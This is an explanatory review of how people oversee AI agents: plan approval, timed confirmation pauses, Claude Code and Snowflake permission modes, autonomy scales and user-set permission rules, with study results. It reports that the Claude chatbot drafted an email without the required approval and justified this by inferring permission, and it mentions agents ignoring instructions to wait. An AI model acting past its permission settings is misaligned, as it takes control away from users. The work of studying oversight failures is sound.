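People seem to treat plans differently from single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. But plans may also be wrong more often, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for a better version, whereas rejecting a request to run tests mostly delays the work.

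Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a plan come with the choices "Proceed", "Edit" and "Handle it Myself". "Edit" is an advantage over an ordinary permission prompt because the user can correct the plan instead of accepting or refusing it whole. The article also sets a target of users accepting more than 85% of plans without changes. This is a doubtful measure of success, because users who approve every plan without reading it would also raise the acceptance rate.

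### Stopping partway to check

After the user approves a plan, the agent can stop for approval at planned confirmation points before the work is finished. At each point, the user judges whether the work so far is right. Confirmation points depend on how far the task has progressed, whereas permission prompts depend on the kind of action that comes next.

Zhou and colleagues decided where an agent should pause based on what their eight participants did when its result was wrong. The participants confirmed the problem, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. Frequent pauses make users spend more time confirming, but when pauses are rare, an early mistake spoils more of the work and users have more steps to search.

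Their model assumes that each step has a known probability of success, and that once one step is wrong, everything after it is wrong too. A ten-step task with 90% reliability at each step then succeeds from start to finish only about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If the user has verified the work up to step *i* and the next pause comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is

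*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*D* + *K* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *C* is the time to confirm the state at *j*, and *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. The sum runs over every step *m* between *i* and *j* where the first error could occur. For each such step, the model adds the time to search from the last verified step to the error (*D*), to correct the agent (*K*) and to redo the work from the error onwards (*R*). The software starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next pause for each step.

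In one example, a task has five steps. The first two each succeed 70% of the time and the other three between 85% and 90%, and every check or repeated step takes the same amount of time. A user who has verified the first step should check again after the second step, after the third, and at the end. The agent should pause where it is unreliable and early in the task, when a mistake would spoil the most work.

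Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person did every task once with the scheduled pauses and once with a single check at the end. All of these runs contained a planted error, and each participant also did one run without an error.

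Tasks took 228.9 seconds on average with the pauses and 264.7 seconds without them, a reduction of 13.54%. Almost all of the reduction came from early errors, where the pauses shortened the task by about 29%. They shortened it by about 2% for errors in the middle and lengthened it by 4.5% for late errors. Each check was also 38% shorter, because the user had to consider only the latest steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the pauses and seven preferred to check at the end.

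The comparison favours pauses, partly because a single check at the end is easy to beat when nearly every run contains an error. The success rates that Zhou and colleagues used to set the schedule imply that only about a third of tasks would finish without a mistake. With a more reliable agent, the same model would produce a schedule with fewer pauses. They tested other schedules only in simulations, so the experiment doesn't show how people would fare if they had to confirm every step.

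The model also measures only time. If an agent books a flight for the wrong date between two pauses, the user will spot the mistake quickly at the next pause, but the agent will already have paid. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions add compulsory pauses for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Relying on users' own sense of where to check may not be enough, since many participants considered the shopping task trivial and expected few checks, although the agents frequently failed at it.

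### Fewer, richer prompts or a question every time

The argument for asking every time is that nobody has to predict which actions will matter. Wang, Li and Tian say that approval while the agent is running gives a strong guarantee because every sensitive action waits for explicit consent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents refuse blanket permissions and prefer a separate question each time.

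The guarantee depends on people answering correctly, though, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. It also requires someone to be at the screen. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that when a script starts Claude Code with no mode set, the software denies any action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance. Even when someone is present, one interviewee said, an agent that needs a click every ten seconds no longer saves time.

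Zhong and colleagues propose asking users less often and about more concrete things. Their experimental filesystem, YoloFS, lets commands run immediately but keeps all file changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. It asks beforehand only about sensitive access, because reading a secret can't be undone. The programmer would not be asked to approve `python3 setup.py` itself, but if the program tried to read her login key, she would get a prompt naming that file. At the end, she could see which files had changed. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. This result doesn't show whether people would spot a harmful change in the final list.

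More detailed prompts may not improve users' decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a test of a new display of an agent's steps. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. The display showed steps the agent had already taken, so the result may not apply to prompts. If it does, more detailed prompts could make matters worse, because a confident user has less reason to open the file. Users may also leave the added detail unread. Of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because they lack time, are tired or find there is too much of it.

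Wang, Li and Tian are more hopeful, and point to browser security warnings, which most people ignored until designers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice the default. But a designer can find good wording for a browser warning once, because browsers warn about a few recurring situations, while an agent can put together a command that nobody has seen before.

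Neither approach suits every action. Prompting the user before each edit adds little when she can inspect and reverse the edits afterwards, and it uses up attention she will need later. A separate prompt makes more sense for actions she can't undo. Smashing Magazine's list of cases that always need a preview is a reasonable start: irreversible actions, payments of any size, sharing information with others, and significant changes that are hard to undo. In the web shop, the agent could edit freely and ask before each push, showing every change about to go out. An agent booking travel could compare fares without interruption and ask before paying, showing the date and price copied from the booking page so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account of what it selected.

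## Permission modes and autonomy levels

By choosing a permission mode, the programmer can get roughly that arrangement, in which the agent edits freely but asks before each push. A permission mode is a setting that determines which kinds of action the agent can take without asking, which need the user's approval and which the software blocks. It applies to every action until the mode changes, whereas an answer to a permission prompt covers one action or one class of actions.

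An autonomy level describes how much an agent does between points at which a person is involved. The user sets the mode, but the level also depends on what the user and the agent do afterwards. Suppose two programmers start the same task in the same mode. One watches the edits appear and interrupts twice, while the other leaves and comes back an hour later. The second programmer's agent worked with more autonomy.

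### Claude Code's six modes

The 24 November 2026 version of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes six modes. The table applies them to the bug fix, assuming that the programmer has no standing rules or sandbox and can use auto mode. "Model decides" means that a second model automatically reviews the action.

| Mode | Editing the discount code | Running the tests | Pushing | Status bar |
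|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks | Asks | Asks | "manual mode on" |
| `acceptEdits` | Runs | Asks | Asks | "accept edits on" |
| `plan` | Blocked until she approves a plan | Model decides | Model decides | "plan mode on" |
| `auto` | Runs | Model decides | Model decides | "auto mode on" |
| `dontAsk` | Refused | Refused | Refused | "don't ask on" |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs | Runs | Runs | "bypass permissions on" |

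In all six modes, the agent can read the project's files without asking. `acceptEdits` also lets it change files and run seven common file commands in the working directory (here, the project folder). `dontAsk` allows whatever Manual would allow without asking, plus anything a rule has approved in advance, and blocks the rest. Anthropic intends `dontAsk` for unattended scripts and recommends `bypassPermissions` only inside an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can't damage the user's own computer.

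Each mode has exceptions. Deny rules block actions even in `bypassPermissions`, and every mode has special handling for commands that would delete the user's home folder. In auto mode, the terminal now shows a prompt for such a command and refuses it if nobody answers within two minutes. According to the 23 September version of the same page, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the reviewing model made that decision. A user who had learned the September behaviour would have been wrong about this case two months later, even though the label on the screen was the same.

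In the terminal, pressing Shift+Tab cycles from auto to Manual, `acceptEdits`, `plan` and back to auto. The cycle includes `bypassPermissions` only if the user made it available at launch, and it never includes `dontAsk`. In the code editor VS Code, the user clicks an indicator and picks a mode by name. Some answers to prompts also change the mode. A prompt for a shell command may offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and approving a plan switches the session to the mode named in the answer. Asking the agent in the chat to change the mode has no effect.

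The status bar shows a pause symbol before "manual mode on" and "plan mode on", and a double arrow before the other four labels. `dontAsk`, which refuses anything not approved in advance, has the same symbol as `bypassPermissions`, which allows almost everything, so users have to read the words to tell them apart.

### Why the modes are not steps on a scale

Claude Code's permission modes don't form a scale from strict to loose, in which each mode would permit everything the stricter ones do and more.

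Plan mode is stricter than Manual about edits but looser about commands. It blocks the edit to the discount code, which Manual would allow if the programmer approved it. But it lets a model decide whether to run the tests, a decision Manual leaves to the programmer.

Auto mode prompts the user far less often than `acceptEdits` overall, but it can be safer when the agent deletes files. Suppose the project folder contains the only copy of a spreadsheet of customer orders, and the agent tries to delete it while tidying up. In `acceptEdits`, the command runs without the user's approval. In auto mode, it goes to the reviewing model, which by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

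With no permission rules set, Manual and `dontAsk` allow the same actions without asking. For any other action, such as pushing code, Manual makes the agent wait for an answer, so a programmer at her desk can approve it. In `dontAsk`, the software refuses the action immediately and the agent carries on. If a script runs overnight, Manual could leave the agent waiting until morning, while `dontAsk` could leave the task half done.

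To predict how a permission mode will behave, a user has to know who decides whether an action is allowed, which actions the mode covers, and whether the system asks for approval or refuses when nobody has approved an action.

### What the names leave out

The name `acceptEdits` suggests changes to the text of files, but the seven file commands that the mode approves include `rm` and `rmdir`, which delete files and folders. Someone who skimmed the September page could miss this, because its overview table listed "`mkdir`, `touch`, `mv`, `cp`, etc." and the deletion commands appeared only further down. Most respondents to Salerno and colleagues were wary of letting an agent delete files, and someone with the same concern could easily choose `acceptEdits` without realising that it allows deletion.

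`dontAsk` is the most misleading of the mode names. "Don't ask me" usually means "go ahead", as "don't ask again" does in Claude Code's own permission prompts, but in `dontAsk` mode Claude Code refuses instead of asking. A third-party guide on machina.gg warns that `bypassPermissions` and `dontAsk` both "remove all safeguards", which is wrong about `dontAsk`. One guide doesn't show how common this misunderstanding is, but even someone explaining the modes to other people made the mistake. The mistake is at least a cautious one, since it overstates the risk of `dontAsk`. Mistaking `bypassPermissions` for a mode that refuses actions would be much more dangerous.

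The label "plan mode on" can describe two situations. Normally the software blocks edits until the user approves a plan. But if the user started an interactive terminal session with `bypassPermissions` available, Claude Code doesn't enforce the block. It still instructs the model not to edit, but any edit the model attempts goes through without a prompt. In that session, only an instruction to the model protects the files, and a similar instruction to wait failed to protect Summer Yue's email.

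### A mode picker with three choices

Snowflake's agent, CoCo, which works with company data, has only three modes. In Default Approvals, it asks the user about new or risky actions. In Auto, it asks only when an action looks risky or doesn't match the user's request, and in Bypass Approvals it almost never asks. Auto, still a preview feature, is close to the risk-adaptive approval that Wang, Li and Tian proposed.

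Default Approvals is generally the strictest of the three modes, Auto is in the middle, and Bypass Approvals is the loosest. Automations, which are tasks that keep running after the chat ends, are an exception. Creating one always triggers a prompt in Default Approvals and Bypass Approvals, but in Auto the reviewing model can approve it, so users may see fewer prompts in Auto than in Bypass Approvals.

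Snowflake's CoCo also uses a web browser, and in every mode it asks before running code in a web page or reading the clipboard, which may hold a password. A browser agent for shopping or travel could treat payments the same way and ask before buying a ticket, whichever mode the user chose.

Anthropic's Cowork, the agent from the incident with the family photographs, goes further in hiding the choice. It has permission modes separate from Claude Code's, but as of September its tab in the desktop app showed no mode selector until an account had a mode beyond the default. Hiding the selector keeps people who use Cowork for everyday tasks from misreading it, but also leaves them without a label showing which actions will run without asking them first.

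### How mode errors happen

A mode error is an action that would be right in a different mode from the current one. *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (Aviation Today, 2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player, but turns off the television because the remote is still in TV mode. Some people, including pilots, got so tired of this that they went back to separate remotes. The consequences are worse in a cockpit, where similar inputs in different modes can have drastically different results.

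Mode errors are slips in Norman's sense, but they are only partly the user's fault. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes them as a breakdown between person and machine that requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that responds to the same input differently in different modes.

Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, extended the idea to automation that people supervise. Extra modes give the supervisor more ways to do a task, but she also has to know more about the system, choose the mode that suits the situation, and keep track of both the current mode and what the automation is doing in it. Cockpit automation makes the current mode harder to track because it can change modes without an immediate command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude.

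An agent's user is in a similar position, and her error may be to do nothing. In Manual mode, the programmer can type her request and plan to read the change when the prompt to approve the push appears. That plan fails in auto mode because the reviewing model normally allows pushes to the project's own repository, so the change reaches her colleagues without a prompt.

A user could end up in auto mode without choosing it. Auto mode was already the default on several plans, and from version 2.1.283 every interactive session in the terminal or VS Code starts in it unless something else sets the mode. Terminal users get one notice, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode. According to the September page, the first session after the relevant upgrade could still start in Manual, so a user who checked the mode right after upgrading might have seen no change.

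The new starting mode also changes the result of pressing Shift+Tab twice, which leads to plan mode from Manual but to `acceptEdits` from auto. A programmer used to pressing the keys twice to get a plan before any edits would now allow the agent to edit and delete files in the project folder. The status bar would show the correct mode, but people acting from habit are less likely to look at it.

In plan mode, Shift+Tab also leaves the mode while the agent is still planning but approves the plan once the finished plan is on the screen. To leave without approving at that point, the user has to press Esc first. The September page said that Shift+Tab leaves plan mode "without approving a plan" and made no exception for the approval prompt. Either the behaviour has since changed or those instructions were incomplete, and a user who learned from them could approve a plan by accident when trying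 to leave.

Other mode errors happen when a mode carries over from an earlier session. Unless a setting fixes the starting mode, the VS Code extension starts new conversations in the mode the user last picked, if that was Manual, Edit automatically (its label for `acceptEdits`) or Auto. A choice of Plan or Bypass permissions applies to one conversation only. The desktop app remembers most choices separately for each folder. Remembering the mode is a reasonable convenience, but a programmer who picked Auto on Friday for a throwaway experiment may find on Monday that the VS Code extension also starts in Auto for the web shop.

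CoCo's setting applies more widely, because switching the mode in one chat switches it for every chat in every project on the machine. Someone who turns on Bypass Approvals for a harmless batch of edits could also be turning it on for a second chat connected to real customer data. Snowflake advises users to switch back as soon as the task is done, but they have to remember to do this just as they are moving on to something else.

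Claude Code also pauses auto mode by itself and brings back permission prompts after the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Approving the action in the prompt then resumes auto mode, though the user may have meant only to allow that action.

### Making the current mode harder to miss

*Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* reports that Norman's research on mode errors led him to recommend better feedback. The system's state should be easy to see, unambiguous if possible, and shown in a way that makes the available options apparent. Claude Code's status bar shows the current mode, but a user who cycles through modes with a key can't see which one the next press will select. A list such as the one in VS Code shows all the options and lets the user choose any of them directly, whatever the current mode. Typing `/plan` before a request in the terminal also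 works regardless of the current mode.

The feedback also has to reach the screen the user is looking at. Claude Code lets people follow a session running on their computer from a phone. The phone shows the session's current mode unless it is `bypassPermissions`, the mode with the fewest checks. The session never reports that mode, so if someone switches to it in the terminal, the phone continues to show the previous one.

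A clearer display only helps people who know what the modes do. A user who reads "don't ask on" and thinks everything will run knows which mode is on but misunderstands what it does, which is a mistake rather than a slip. A bigger label wouldn't help her because the wording itself is misleading. A label such as "refuses unapproved actions" would correct the misunderstanding.

### Autonomy scales from Sheridan and Verplank to Feng

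Researchers ranked degrees of automation long before coding agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of underwater machines. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting alone. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model that also divides automation by type of work, such as gathering information, choosing what to do and doing it, and each type can have its own level.

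*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five levels based on the user's role. The table applies these levels to the bug fix.

| Level and user's role | How the bug fix goes | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | She plans and does the work, and the agent helps when she calls on it | Direct everything |
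| 2, collaborator | She and the agent divide the work between them | Edit the plan and take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks her how discounts should combine | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4, approver | The agent does the work and needs only her "yes" for the push | Approve or reject, and supply missing passwords |
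| 5, observer | The agent fixes the bug and publishes the change | Read the log and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that works differently at each level, though its model, tools and request stay the same. They class OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, as level 2.

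Claude Code's modes don't correspond to these levels one to one. When the programmer edits the agent's proposed plan directly, she is a collaborator. If she then approves it and continues in auto mode, she is close to an approver, but she can still interrupt and redirect the agent, which an approver on this scale doesn't normally do. Manual mode is harder to place because it involves her in nearly every action, which suggests the agent has low autonomy, but if she only clicks "yes", she is an approver (level 4).

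The level numbers also don't carry over from one scale to another, so "a level 3 agent" means little unless the speaker names the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. In one, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", which takes on substantial work but only when a person calls on it. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant at level 3. Another scale ranks systems partly by how many kinds of task they can do, which is closer to capability than to autonomy.

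### The case for one dial and the case against it

A single dial lets users choose how involved to be without learning about rules, reviewers or sandboxes. Autonomy levels are also useful to people who never use the controls. *TrustX* points to the levels of driving automation, which regulators and the car industry use as a reference, and argues that higher autonomy calls for more rigorous governance. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an independent body states the highest level an agent can operate at, given particular tools and a particular environment.

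The main objection to a dial is that it combines choices users may want to make separately. Claude Code's auto mode changes who approves actions and also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. A programmer might want fewer permission prompts but still want the agent to ask how the discounts should combine. She might also want the reverse, and Anthropic offers a separate setting that makes the agent more proactive in a mode that still prompts for permission.

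Another part of the objection comes from Feng and colleagues themselves, who distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. The reverse is true of an agent that has many tools but often asks for feedback. The calculator agent would appear to be the greater concern on a dial that shows only autonomy. Two agents with the same tools can also be closer in risk than their levels suggest. Feng and colleagues observe that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if a simple approval is all that separates them.

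A dial seems good enough when its steps are in order and the user can easily reverse her choice. It is a poor guide when she needs to know whether a particular action, such as a push, will wait for her approval. In that case, the interface should also show a short list of the actions that still require it.

It is also unclear how to verify an agent's autonomy level. Feng and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of tasks with a person on standby. The agent first works alone, and if it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, the person takes a larger part in each new round until it does. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level. But an agent with a better model needs less help, so its level could rise even if nobody changed how it is designed to involve its user. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

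### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) instead treats autonomy as emerging from the model, the user and the product together. The study used records from Claude Code and from other companies' software that runs on Anthropic's models.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

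Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible and fits what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues about redirecting agents during a run. But not every interruption is a safety check. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input regardless of how closely they supervise.

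The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the growth was smooth and didn't jump with each new model, Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. Anthropic also notes that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in less time.

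Even with a large dataset, the comparison between new and experienced users can't show that experience changes people. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the beginning. To show that people change with experience, a study would have to compare the same users' early sessions with their later ones.

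Claude Code's default has also changed since the study. At the time, it asked for approval by default, so users had to choose full automatic approval. Sessions now start in auto mode, so a high rate of automatic approval could just mean that users left the setting alone. Anthropic also warns that the results come from one company's models, that Claude itself classified the records, and that programmers can test an agent's work more easily than people in many other fields can.

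Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from that conclusion, but the poor results of its own test with dangerous prompts do support the part about approvals. The case for monitoring is weaker because the logs don't show when users should have interrupted but didn't. Nobody can tell whether interrupting 9% of turns is enough without knowing how often the agent was doing something wrong.

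## Rules set in advance and review by a second model

Interrupting an agent works only if the user is watching when it goes wrong. A user who doesn't want to watch or answer a prompt for every action can set rules in advance or let a second model decide which actions to allow.

A rule gives the same answer every time, but the user has to anticipate the action when she writes it. Although a reviewing model can assess actions nobody anticipated, the user can't know beforehand which ones it will allow. Claude Code and Codex let users combine the two. For example, the programmer could leave most commands to the reviewing model and add a rule that every push needs her approval.

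### Rules about commands and rules about consequences

Rules for coding agents describe the actions they cover in technical terms, such as the name of a tool, the path of a folder or a pattern that the text of a command must match. For example, the pattern `Bash(git push *)` covers commands that begin with `git push`. A programmer can work out fairly exactly which commands it matches, but someone who has never used a terminal could not write it.

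Yan designed rules for people without a software background. The rules describe consequences, so the user decides whether the agent may spend money, send or publish information, delete something or access private information. Each rule applies to every tool with that consequence, whatever the tool's name.

| | Technical rule | Consequence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Refuse commands that match `git push *` | Never send or publish information |
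| What the user must know | Which tools and commands exist and what they do | What she is willing to let happen |
| What the software must do | Compare the text of a command with a pattern | Work out what each tool can do |
| Typical failure | A differently worded action has the same effect | The rule covers wanted and unwanted actions alike, or the software mislabels a tool |

To apply a consequence rule, software has to identify what each tool does, for example that a tool for answering invitations sends information to someone. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and uses a language model to label each tool from its name, description and list of inputs. Three people independently labelled 120 tools for comparison. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's full set of action labels matched theirs 69.0% of the time, and its main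 label matched 90.0% of the time.

Yan then simulated a user who forbids one category of action. The program failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate in ordinary use might be lower. Still, a ban that misses this many tools is unreliable, and Yan advises against relying on the labels alone. The labels also describe a tool's general abilities, so the program can't distinguish a harmless use of a versatile tool from a risky one.

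Technical rules avoid this guesswork, but many users write them very broadly. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands. Of the users it counted, 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice allow nearly as much. Almost half of active users had therefore in effect allowed everything if those percentages are shares of all active users, or about a quarter if they are shares of only those who had written a rule.

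### What people did with their own rules

Yan also ran an experiment on how people use consequence rules. It didn't depend on the labelling model, because Yan had assigned the categories beforehand. The 113 participants were US adults who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning.

The assistant attempted 18 actions, and the participant's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages. Every participant saw the same plain descriptions of these actions.

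One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model had cleared eight of the required actions to run beforehand, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven overreach actions. A third group set its own rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of the four consequences. These rules didn't cover five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, which ran automatically.

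| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people who used model review (3.2 to 25.8). They therefore allowed about 1.4 and 1.0 more unrequested actions per person, respectively. Participants allowed nearly all of the required actions, so the groups that blocked more overreach didn't do so by refusing everything.

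Rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but they didn't reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The saving could grow over weeks of use, since people only set the rules once.

The protection was weak because people mostly chose "ask". Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Of the group's 245 overreach actions, 199 triggered permission prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so the assistant carried out 148 in total.

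This group approved 66.8% of the overreach prompts it saw, compared with 40.3% among people asked to approve every action and 46.1% among those with model review. Its approval rate was the highest for each of the seven actions. Part of this difference arose because more permissive people saw more of the prompts. For example, a participant who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompt about reading messages.

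But that can't explain the whole difference. Counting everyone in the group, including those whose rules blocked the action automatically, 19 of 35 people (54%) let the assistant read private messages. Among people who had to approve each action, 12 of 34 (35%) did.

Yan's data don't show why the rule-setters approved more. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk, or assumed that any action that reached them had passed some check. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the people who answered the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach.

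### How much weight Yan's result can bear

The day was scripted and took about 11 minutes, and no participant could lose real money or data. People might set their rules more carefully for their own bank account, or less carefully after a month without trouble. The designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show that writing one's own rules caused the weaker protection.

Yan at first assigned participants at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to enlarge it. These later participants might have differed from the rest, but they didn't create the result, because the gap was larger among the people assigned at random. Only 16 of those people set rules, and the gap was 25.0 points compared with approving every action and 19.0 points compared with model review.

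Testing several comparisons raises the chance that one will look reliable by luck. After Yan corrected for this, the difference between user-set rules and approving every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between user-set rules and model review did not (corrected p = 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that user-set rules protected less than approving every action, but only suggestive evidence that they protected less than model review.

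The reviewing model in the experiment passed every doubtful action to the user, whereas Claude Code's reviewing model usually blocks such actions. If the experiment's model had blocked the ten actions it passed to the user, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions but also three required ones: moving a promotional email to the trash, booking the ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

Another limit of Yan's measure of protection is that it counts an unrequested action as overreach even if the user would have welcomed it, so blocking less overreach is not always worse for the user. All 31 rule-setters who saw a prompt about phoning the airport approved it, and many were probably glad of the offer. But some approvals contradicted what participants had said before the task, when Yan asked them about similar actions. When a prompt proposed an action they had answered with "never",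 they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

### What an "ask" rule decides

A "never" rule settles the outcome before the agent tries anything, but an "ask" rule leaves the decision to the user. She has to make it later, in the middle of whatever she is doing, with no more protection than a permission prompt gives her. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule.

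The protection an "ask" rule gives depends entirely on how the user answers, although its place between "allow" and "never" on the screen makes it look like a medium level of protection. In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules in advance refused only a third of the overreaching actions they were asked to approve. Yet they reported as much control as the other groups did, so feeling in control is a poor sign that a user's rules are working.

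Choosing "ask" was often reasonable because three of the four categories contained both required and unrequested actions, and someone who foresaw this had good reason not to set one rule for the whole category. For example, a rule against deleting anything would have saved the old timesheet but also left the duplicate itinerary in place.

Coarse categories explain only part of the preference for "ask". In the private information category, both of the assistant's actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They couldn't know what the assistant would try later in the day.

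Yan suggests showing users examples of actions that would trigger prompts again and estimating how many prompts to expect. Software could also propose narrower rules based on users' repeated answers, such as allowing messages to one colleague while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. The experiment didn't test these ideas, and narrower rules would take more work to set up and maintain.

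The effect of an "ask" rule can also depend on the permission mode. According to Anthropic, when an action matches an "ask" rule, Claude Code still prompts the user in auto mode but refuses the action in `dontAsk` mode.

### From a setting to what happens

Even a decisive rule protects the user only if the software applies it the way she understands it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 research proposals for letting individual users set an agent's permissions, and classifies each one at three points between the user's choice and the agent's action.

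| Point | What proposals do there |
|---|---|
| The user states a policy | She picks from fixed options, writes plain language or structured rules, labels data as private or public, writes a program, or states nothing |
| Software turns it into something it can apply | It uses her choice exactly, converts it by a fixed procedure, has a model convert it, or has a model predict a policy from her request |
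| Something checks the agent's actions | Ordinary software, a model, code that a model wrote, an outside tool or the user does the checking, or the agent merely tries to comply |

The classification helps explain why similar settings can differ in strength. Two products might both offer the setting "never delete files", but one checks each deletion with ordinary software, while the other gives the setting to a model that judges whether an action counts as deletion. Users of the second product also depend on the model's judgment.

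Michael and Roesner found that the proposals had three main aims, but none fully achieved all three. Twelve aimed to reduce the work of stating permissions, eleven used formal methods to give their rules an exact meaning, and twelve enforced their rules deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same answer unless the user decides otherwise.

They also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They then requested the same tasks under each available setting and compared what happened with what they had expected from that setting.

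The products tended either to prompt often or to leave decisions to a model with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT worked in a remote browser where they could not set any permissions, and it opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. Codex had a visible setting for automatic review that was off by default, but turning it on applied the review to every tool in the session.

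The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the setting was "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the call to the mail tool was marked as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

Michael and Roesner conclude that a model was silently reviewing actions under this setting, but this is an inference, because outsiders can't inspect the software and a chatbot's account of its own behavior is weak evidence. The missing prompt is better established, because they reproduced the problem at least three times in June and July. They told Anthropic about it on 2 July.

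An unsent draft does little harm, and many users who had asked for one would be happy to skip the approval prompt. But the name "Needs approval" doesn't suggest that a model may give the approval. A user who wanted to approve every draft herself couldn't, because the only other settings were to always allow drafts or to block them. She might also never notice the exception, because people rarely look for a prompt that doesn't appear.

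### What automatic review checks and what skips it

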